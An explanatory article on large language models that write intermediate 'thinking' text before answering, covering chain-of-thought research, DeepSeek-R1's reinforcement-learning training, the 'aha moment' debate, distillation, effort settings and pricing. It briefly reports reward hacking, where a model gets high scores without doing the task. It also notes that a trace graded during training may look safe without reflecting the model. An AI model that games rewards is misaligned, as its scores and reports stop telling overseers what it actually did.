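# What "thinking model" means: intermediate steps in language models and whether they amount to thought

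## What is a thinking model, and where does the name come from?

A thinking model, or reasoning model, is a large language model trained to generate intermediate text before it gives an answer. Given a mathematics problem, it first writes out its working, which can run to thousands of words, and then the solution. OpenAI released the first widely known thinking model, o1, in September 2024. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed within six months, and companies now build the ability into their general models. Researchers broadly agree that the extra text raises accuracy on many hard problems. They disagree about why it helps, how much it shows of what happened inside the model, and whether "thinking" is the right word for the process.

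### Tokens, forward passes and the context window

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its network takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. During the pass, each layer of the network turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. The software running the model then picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and starts the next pass on the longer sequence. A reply of five hundred words therefore takes at least several hundred passes.

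The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. On its next pass, the model can use everything in the window, which holds the user's question, any instructions from the company, and the model's own output so far.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot adapt the computation in a pass to the difficulty of the question. If the answer has to begin with the next token, the work behind that token must fit into a single pass. A model that writes other tokens first gets another pass for each of them, and it can write partial results into the text for later passes to use.

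The tokens between the question and the answer are called intermediate tokens. All the intermediate tokens for one question, read as text, form the trace, or chain of thought. The definition of a thinking model includes "trained to" because almost any language model will write out steps if the user asks for them. A thinking model writes them by default because of its training, which is done mostly through rewards for correct final answers.

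### One run, from question to answer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When a model had to say immediately how many apples the cafeteria had, it answered 27 instead of 9.

Suppose a thinking model gets the same question, in the format that the Chinese company DeepSeek set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The context window holds a short instruction and the question. The model first generates an opening marker, a tag that contains the word "think", and then the trace. It might begin by restating that there were 23 apples and that lunch took 20, and then write "23 − 20 =". The pass that produces the next token has to do one subtraction, and it produces "3". That 3 is now part of the text, so when the model gets to the 6 new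 apples, it only has to add 3 + 6. After writing "9", it may check the sum or try another method. Eventually it generates a closing marker and then the answer, 9 apples.

The same network produces both the trace and the answer. After the closing marker it keeps predicting tokens in the same way, and training has made an answer likely at that point. The markers also let the surrounding software separate the trace from the answer and show users the full trace, a summary of it or none of it.

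Real traces are longer and untidier. *DeepSeek-R1* prints part of one from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental forerunner of R1. The problem is an equation with one square root nested inside another. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers call this rethinking in "an anthropomorphic tone". Readers of such a passage will find it hard not to picture a person working on the problem, which is a good part of why the name has stuck.

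### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

The technique is older than the name "thinking model". Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues (2017) with the idea of solving mathematical word problems through intermediate steps in ordinary language. In 2021, Nye and colleagues adopted the technique, calling the extra output "intermediate tokens" and the place where the model wrote it a "scratchpad".

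In their simplest experiment, Nye and colleagues trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to add numbers of up to eight digits. For the models with a scratchpad, the training text for 29 + 57 put the working between two markers (9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0) and the answer, 86, after the closing marker. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while even the largest model without one failed. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely and those with one improved steadily with size. In a second task, evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised a trained model's accuracy from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent.

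Taken literally, the definition of a thinking model covers these systems too. Nobody called them that, partly because the researchers had worked out the steps themselves and taught them to the systems for one narrow task at a time.

Wei and colleagues got models to write intermediate steps without training them to do so. They put worked examples into the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, and the model imitated the pattern on a new question. They defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" that lead to an answer. They wrote that the text could be read as a solution, but that "chain of thought" better conveyed that it mimics a step-by-step thought process, whereas solutions and explanations usually come after the answer. They were therefore using the word "thought" as a comparison. The method helped only very large models, of around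 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than they did without them.

A 2026 survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, still distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought. It describes a scratchpad as a workspace where the model stores results for later steps to reuse, and a chain of thought as merely passing through intermediate values in order. This distinction is hard to maintain at the level of the network, because in both cases the steps are tokens in the context window that any later pass can use.

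The verb "think" came into use here a few months after the noun "thought". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question. They ran the model twice, first to produce the steps and then to produce the answer. The input to the second run was the question and the steps, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the method raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems. Using eight worked examples instead gave higher accuracy, 93.0 and 48.7 per cent. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

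In that sentence, "think" is an instruction to produce a certain kind of text, not a description of what the model does. The instruction works on a model trained on human writing, where people who say they will go step by step tend to do so.

### The first models with "thinking" in their names

OpenAI turned the instruction to think into a description of its model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, says that the model "thinks before it answers", which the same sentence explains as producing "a long internal chain of thought". The post does not define reasoning. It compares the model's process to the way "a human may think for a long time before responding to a difficult question", and lists habits the model learned in training, such as correcting mistakes and trying another approach when one fails. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74 per cent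 on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem, against 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the new models "a specialized extension of the chain of thought prompting pattern".

Google put the word "thinking" into a product name with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which appeared on 19 December 2024, according to *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"* (Willison, 2024). Google's documentation described a model "trained to generate the 'thinking process' the model goes through". Google had dropped its quotation marks around the term three months later, when its DeepMind chief technology officer wrote in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) of "thinking models, capable of reasoning through their thoughts before responding". He also defined reasoning,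 more fully than any of the other companies did, as the ability to "analyze information, draw logical conclusions, incorporate context and nuance, and make informed decisions". This definition doesn't mention intermediate text, so a model could have all these abilities and still answer at once. Google thus uses "reasoning" for what a system can do and "thinking" for the procedure of writing before answering.

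DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is a reasoning model?*, calls it a milestone because DeepSeek published its training process in detail, while earlier developers had kept theirs secret. DeepSeek's text has no formal definition either. It calls reasoning "the cornerstone of human intelligence" and describes the model as learning patterns such as self-reflection and verification. The instruction that R1-Zero received with every training question is more revealing. It describes an assistant that "thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" before answering. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that instruction, and chose the tag with "think" in it, before the model had learned to produce any long trace.

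Anthropic followed on 24 February 2025 with an "extended thinking" mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented the model as "both an ordinary LLM and a reasoning model in one" and compared it to the human brain, which handles both quick replies and deep reflection. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) added that the mode allows "the very same model to give itself more time". Anthropic said the model was the first such hybrid on the market, while Bergmann, writing for IBM, says the first was IBM's Granite 3.2, released earlier the same month. Each company is describing its own product, and it is more interesting that both arrived at the same design within weeks.

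That design became the standard. Kavukcuoglu announced in March 2025 that Google would build thinking into all its models, and OpenAI now lists o1 as deprecated. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), a critique of the field's vocabulary, cites Alibaba's Qwen 3 model family, where thinking is a parameter that a developer sets to true or false. So in 2026 "thinking model" often means a general model with thinking turned on, and the same network may think before answering one question and answer the next directly. A score for such a model is hard to interpret without knowing which setting produced it.

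The older terms are still in use. The 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses "large reasoning models" for the systems, and both "reasoning traces" and "thinking tokens" for the same text. Its author recalls that scare quotes around "reasoning" were common in 2024 and thinks they now look almost churlish.

### What "thinking" can refer to

Even people who accept the word "thinking" use it to mean different things. Sometimes they mean the trace. For example, Anthropic must mean text when it counts "thinking tokens" towards the price of a reply, or lets developers cap them at any number up to 128,000.

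"Thinking" can also mean the activations, the numbers inside the network. Anthropic warns that the visible "thought process" may not represent "what's going on in the model's mind". The "thought process" here is the trace, and the "mind", if the metaphor refers to anything measurable, is the computation in the forward passes. In the apple problem, the trace contains "23 − 20 = 3", but the network produced that 3 through many multiplications and additions that don't appear in the text. The method it used may or may not have been anything like subtraction.

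A third use of "thinking" refers to the whole loop, which spans multiple passes. In each pass the network computes, a token is added to the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next pass. OpenAI's finding that o1 improves with "more time spent thinking" concerns this loop, since only a running process takes time and uses computing power, unlike a trace saved in a file. Someone who asks whether a thinking model thinks, meaning the running system, is probably asking about the loop.

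For the o1 series, OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of the trace and withheld the trace itself. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the policy of not revealing raw traces. A summary can leave out a false start or smooth over a gap, and because it describes the trace, it is two steps removed from the model's activations. Users will still naturally call it the model's thinking, because it is the only version they see.

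Confusion starts when people apply a statement that is true of one of these to another. For example, "the thinking was in English" can be true of a trace but has no clear meaning for activations. Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* told users that the model "shows its thought process so you can see why it responded" as it did. This assumes that the text users can read shows what caused the answer, and that assumption needs evidence.

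### Three claims

The statement that a model thinks before it answers can also carry claims of very different strength.

- The technical claim is that the model generates intermediate tokens before its answer. Example: "The model wrote 60 tokens of working and then gave the answer 9."
- The functional claim is that the steps do the work of reasoning, so that the answer depends on them roughly as a conclusion depends on its premises. Example: "The model answered 9 because it had first worked out that 3 apples were left."
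- The mental claim is that the model has thoughts, in the sense in which people have them. Example: "The model was thinking about the apples."

Anyone with access to the raw output can check the technical claim. Testing the functional claim requires experiments, such as changing the 3 in the trace to a 5 and seeing whether the answer becomes 11. The functional claim could be false even if the technical claim is true, if the network had settled on 9 during its first pass and the written steps had no effect on the answer. No experiment can settle the mental claim on its own, because people must first agree on what having a thought requires. Nor does the mental claim follow from the functional claim without further argument. A person who adds long columns by rote goes through steps that contribute to the result, but may be thinking about something else.

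Published statements seldom keep to one of the three readings. OpenAI's "thinks before it answers" is true on the technical reading but also suggests the other two. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", which is at least a strong functional claim. Bergmann, by contrast, calls phrases like "thought process" more convenient than literal. Wei and colleagues wrote in their title that prompting "elicits reasoning", but in the paper itself they left open whether the network is actually reasoning.

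## How is a model trained to write intermediate steps?

Developers start from a pretrained network, which can already imitate worked solutions. They then train it on selected traces, reward it for writing traces that end in a correct answer, or do both in turn. Many smaller thinking models learn by copying the traces of a larger one.

### What the pretrained model can already do

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text included so much mathematics and code that the model had seen many written-out solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. The base model may therefore have learned part of its way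 of working through problems from other language models.

Published solutions leave out most of the work behind them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) describes a hope behind much of the later training, which is that models have read finished articles and proofs but not the discarded drafts, and might do better if they had those too. Such material is hard to get. OpenAI paid contractors to write step-by-step solutions for a set of school word problems called GSM8K, but doing the same for every subject would cost far too much. Search programs can record their own steps in any quantity, but each program handles only one kind of problem. It is much cheaper to have the model write the traces and keep the good ones.

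### Fine-tuning on traces that worked

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a training loop. It required a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples to show the model the format.

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every question.
2. A program discards every trace that ended in a wrong answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the traces that are left, which means training it to predict their tokens.
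4. The new model goes back to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Nobody checks the traces themselves. Zelikman and colleagues assume that traces leading to correct answers are generally better than those leading to wrong ones.

The loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. For those questions, the researchers gave the model the correct answer and asked for a trace that led to it. Their sample question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning in the sample trace is that the answer should be a place for grocery items and that the cart makes the most sense. Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed the hint, so that the model seemed to have found the answer unaided. They call this step "rationalization", which fits because the model learns to write,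 before its answer, the kind of text it produced when it already had the answer.

Trained with this method, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model thirty times its size scored 73.0 per cent. On sums of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 per cent for training without traces.

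Zelikman and colleagues note that their training loop, STaR, approximates reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes a model's successful attempts more likely. STaR gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model learns only from its correct attempts. With the method behind DeepSeek-R1, the model also learns from its wrong attempts.

### Outcome rewards and the group-relative advantage

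An outcome reward scores only the final answer. DeepSeek's way of turning such rewards into training is called group relative policy optimization, and it comes from the company's earlier work on *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with its own trace, and a verifier gives each answer a reward. The software then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

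A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

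Training then makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. For each answer, the software divides the text's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the network to make the average of these products as large as possible. To limit these changes, the method removes the incentive to push a ratio far beyond 1 and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

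Because the formula compares answers within a group, the credit for a correct answer depends on how hard the question currently is for the model. If only one of eight answers is correct, it would get about +2.65. If seven are correct, each would get only about +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The older standard method used a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from a partial answer how much reward would follow. DeepSeek argues that this is especially difficult with long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Comparing finished answers avoids this problem and removes the need for a second network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, still uses the formula with a reward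 of 1 or 0.

### Good and bad steps get the same credit

With outcome rewards, every token in an answer's trace receives the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. Consider three traces for the apple problem from the previous section:

- "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9."
- "23 − 20 = 4. Wait, that is 3. 3 + 6 = 9."
- "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 8."

If only the first two traces in a group of eight reach the correct answer, the false statement "23 − 20 = 4" gets +1.73, the same as the correct steps around it. The correct subtraction in the last trace gets −0.58.

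Much of this evens out over many groups. A step that makes a right answer more likely will appear more often in correct traces than in wrong ones, so on balance training reinforces it. But training does not, on balance, penalize a harmless detour, and it barely penalizes a mistake that the model reliably corrects. Training of this kind selects text that tends to be followed by a right answer. That gives some support to the functional claim, since helpful steps become more common. It does not reward steps for being valid or readable, or for accurately describing what the network computed. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that the update comes "with no guarantees of trace correctness", and cite experiments in which models did as well or better after training on irrelevant traces.

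The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* describes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If a trace has three steps with normalized scores of −1, +0.5 and +0.5, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, those in the second get +1 and those in the last get +0.5. The tokens in the bad first step no longer get as high an advantage as those in the good steps after it.

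DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 and gave them up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to produce in bulk. Using a neural network to score steps also encourages reward hacking, where the model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly. DeepSeek adds that its failure does not show that the approach cannot work.

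### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model because it hypothesized that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program applied fixed rules, comparing mathematical answers with reference answers or running the model's code against test cases. The format reward was for putting the trace between the "think" tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as a grader here, again for fear of reward hacking.

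During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Nature published the work in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues). Nature Asia's summary gives the same 77.9 per cent for R1-Zero and 79.8 per cent for R1.

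The traces also grew steadily longer, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. The reward neither encouraged nor penalized length directly, so training would favor longer traces that caught more mistakes. At step 8,200, DeepSeek's engineers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek therefore slightly overstates the model's role when it attributes the growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation.

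### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its base model had been trained mostly on text in those two languages, and a reward for correct answers doesn't favor sticking to one of them. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems and to also write and hold a conversation.

The researchers first collected thousands of R1-Zero traces with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more the same way. The language model also translated traces that used more than one language into the language of the question. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these traces, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward based on the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. The resulting model produced about 600,000 traces with correct answers for another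 round of fine-tuning, which also used 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

After the first rewrite, AIME accuracy fell from 77.9 to 59.0 per cent, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. It returned to 74.0 after the next round of reinforcement learning, and the finished R1 scored 79.8. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. Kambhampati and colleagues see this effort to make traces readable as a symptom of treating them as thoughts.

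R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I" because DeepSeek chose first-person examples, which its researchers thought users would find more intuitive and engaging. They concede that this style may create unwarranted trust, and write that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show human-like intelligence. Because DeepSeek deliberately made R1 sound much like a person thinking aloud, that resemblance is weaker evidence that the model thinks.

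A reward that depends on the trace can change how the model writes it. In R1's training, the accuracy rules checked only the answer. The network that scored helpfulness was given only the final summary, a choice DeepSeek says was meant to minimize interference with the underlying reasoning. The safety network was given the whole response, including the trace, and the language reward was computed from the trace. R1 was therefore rewarded for traces that kept to one language and looked safe, whereas almost nothing in R1-Zero's training directly rewarded how it wrote the trace, apart from the tags. This makes a harmless-looking trace from R1 weaker evidence about the model than it would be if traces had not been graded during training.

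### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* presents the passage with "Wait, wait. Wait." as a sign that R1-Zero had taught itself to rethink. To support this, the researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The length limit doubled around then, which may have contributed to the increase.

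Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading a word like "aha" or "wait" as a flash of insight. They argue that no internal state has changed when a model generates "aha", as it has when a person says it, and that the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token as input. This is a good argument against treating the word as a sign of a lasting private realization, but I don't think it settles whether the word reflects anything. Each pass processes all the earlier text, and the network may compute that two lines conflict, which then makes "wait" a likely next token. We can't distinguish this from a habit of writing "wait" at certain places just by counting words.

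Another objection is that the behaviour existed before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers to 500 MATH questions. R1-Zero did so more often, but the answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Self-correction can also occur without such wording. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without any talk of aha moments.

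Some researchers dispute that the behaviour is merely inherited. *SRPO* (2025) reports that a model trained in a similar way did little checking early on, then gradually did more reflection, correction and backtracking. The paper takes this as evidence that the model had developed "self-verification", and compares it to human cognition. But the count would be expected to rise whether the behaviour was new or inherited, since reinforcement learning can make a rare habit common. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" back through earlier stages of training, raises the same problem with a recent report that self-verification emerges in models with a trillion parameters, because the report does not give the base model's rate. The evidence so far favours the view that R1-Zero learned to use a familiar kind of text much more often.

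### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students. The smallest still scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, and the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent.

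DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter base model directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it reached only 47.0 per cent. Still smaller models had done worse in early experiments, where their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. For a small model, then, copying a strong teacher worked better than trial and error and took less computation.

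A distilled model learns to write "wait" by imitating R1's traces, and it isn't rewarded for correct answers during this training. Its traces may look just like R1's even though the two models learned to write them in different ways, so readers can't reliably tell from a trace how a model learned to produce it.

### New ability, or the same ability made reliable?

DeepSeek says that R1-Zero "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", but also that reinforcement learning unlocks a potential that pretrained models already have. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested which description is more accurate.

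Researchers used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Its average score is 2 per cent with one attempt at each problem and about 99 per cent with 256. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 60 per cent and lowers the other to zero, its average score with one attempt rises to 30 per cent, but its score with 256 attempts falls to 50 per cent.

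This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for code and for problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

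A base model given hundreds of attempts could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same for code, which is harder to get right by guessing because it has to pass every test. On the only two problems they checked for this, the base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, beat its base at every k, which suggests that a teacher can add something the student did not have.

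These results are strong evidence about the models tested, but those models were much smaller than R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change the outcome. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. Order could matter because, under the advantage formula, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails in every attempt. Practice on easier problems might help it solve such a problem for the first time.

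Part of the dispute is about what "ability" means. If a model has an ability whenever it succeeds once in several hundred attempts, reinforcement learning added little in these experiments. But most users ask only once, so for them raising the success rate from 2 to 60 per cent in effect gives the model a new ability. The distinction between improving reliability and adding an ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete twenty steps in a row about once in a million attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed about 36 per cent of the time. No one would find the first model's successes by sampling, so in practice the second can do something new, even if the first could already do each step some of the time.

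## How are the steps used, controlled and shown when the model runs?

A trained thinking model can write a long trace, a short one or none for the same question. Developers usually use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and receive its output. Their settings influence how much the model writes before it answers, and they pay for all of that text, including any they can't see.

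### Effort levels, token budgets and adaptive thinking

The usual control in 2026 is an effort level. OpenAI has seven, from "none" to "max", though some models accept only a few. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects "none", so developers can't switch its reasoning off. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels. Claude skips the trace on simple tasks at "low", almost always writes one at "high" (the default), and always writes one at "max", with no limit on depth.

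An effort level influences how many tokens the model uses but doesn't fix the number. Anthropic calls it "soft guidance", and its software writes the level into the prompt, so the model receives it as input. Developers can get a similar effect by adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message, or the opposite effect by adding "Answer directly without deliberating." These sentences work much like Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step". Anthropic recommends changing the effort level first, because the effect of such sentences can depend on their exact wording.

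The same effort level can mean different things for different models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists the effort that each requested level produces on the company's V4 models. Before a change planned for August 2026, a request for "low" gave low effort on V4-Flash but high effort on V4-Pro. This makes it hard to compare different models' benchmark scores "at high effort".

Token budgets are an older control. Google let developers set a budget of 128 to 32,768 intermediate tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a budget of 0 turned the trace off for the smaller 2.5 Flash. The model could still go over or under the budget. Google now recommends levels for its Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic does not accept a fixed budget for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models.

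These companies let the length of the trace vary with the question instead of setting a budget, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. A simple factual question may get no trace, while a debugging problem later in the same conversation gets a long one. Anthropic describes this as Claude deciding whether to think. Presumably, training has made the network more or less likely to produce the markers that open and close a trace, depending on the question.

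The only strict limit is a cap on total output, which covers both the trace and the answer. If the model reaches the cap before finishing its trace, the run stops, and the developer may pay for thousands of tokens without getting an answer. OpenAI says a trace can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 for the trace and answer when they start out.

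### Intermediate tokens between tool calls

Many models can use tools, which are programs such as a search engine or a calendar. The model generates a request, other software runs the program, and the result goes into the context window. Newer models can write further intermediate tokens after each result, which Anthropic's *Thinking* calls interleaved thinking.

In an example from DeepSeek, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first writes that it needs the date and calls a date program, which returns 19 April 2026. It then writes that tomorrow is 20 April and calls a weather program with that date. After the forecast arrives, it writes one more short trace and answers. When the user asks about Guangzhou next, the model already has the date in its context window and goes straight to the weather program.

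In a run like this, the steps before the answer include facts the model did not produce. If the date program returned the wrong day, the model could reason correctly from it and still give the wrong forecast. The answer depends on the whole exchange between the model and its tools, and the trace is only part of that exchange.

Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, which are short notes for the user on what the model has found and what it will do next. These updates arrive in the same kind of "thinking" block as the trace, and the two look alike when a developer asks for summaries.

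### What the model keeps between turns

While a tool runs, the developer's software has to store the conversation so far and send it back with the result. Closed models usually return the trace encrypted so that the software can send it back too. The developer can't read it, but the company's servers can put it back into the context window. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* says that this preserves the "why" behind a decision across several calls.

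Once the model has answered and the user asks something new, practice differs between companies:

| Models | Traces from earlier turns | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Kept by default | A summary, on request |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Kept by default | A summary, on request |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Available if the developer sends back the encrypted copies | A summary, on request |
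| DeepSeek's V4 | Dropped, unless the model called a tool | The full trace |

Keeping the traces from earlier turns has only recently become the default. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 left them out unless developers chose otherwise, and so did Anthropic's Opus models before Opus 4.5. Traces may still be lost when the model changes. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family, and switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier traces but keeps the visible conversation.

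This matters when a user asks a model how it reached an answer, such as where the 9 in the apple problem came from. If the trace is still in the context window, the model can use what it wrote. Otherwise it has only the question and the answer, and has to construct a new explanation. That explanation may still be correct arithmetic, but it can't be a memory of the working, because the model no longer has the working.

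### What the steps cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for intermediate tokens at the price of output, whether or not anyone can read them. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. An answer of 200 tokens without a trace therefore costs:

200 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.004

With 8,000 intermediate tokens before the same answer, the cost is:

(8,000 + 200) × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.164

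The user sees the same 200 tokens but pays 41 times as much. The trace and answer would cost about $0.004 on Claude Haiku 5.5, where output costs $0.50 per million tokens for shorter prompts. That is roughly the price of the Opus answer alone.

If the trace stays in the context window, it counts as input on the next turn. At the Opus input price of $4 per million tokens, an 8,000-token trace adds $0.032, or $0.0016 if the servers can reuse a stored copy of the processed text. Anthropic doesn't charge for producing the summary, but it bills for the full trace. In one of Anthropic's sample responses, the trace used 312 of the 348 output tokens.

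### One longer trace or several traces

Developers can use extra computation to generate a longer trace or make more attempts. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in 2025, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose logarithmically with the number of intermediate tokens, which means each doubling adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds five points, the next five take another 2,000 tokens and the five after that another 4,000.

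Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled the length of the trace directly. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 traces, then stopped it from ending its trace and added "Wait" to make it continue. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 per cent, or about two more problems on a 30-problem exam. Accuracy levelled off as they forced the model to continue more often, and doing so too many times could send it into repetitive loops.

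The other method is to have the model answer the same question several times, with a separate trace each time, and choose among the answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) chose the most common answer. With 40 attempts per question, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. R1-Zero's best AIME score also came from this kind of vote.

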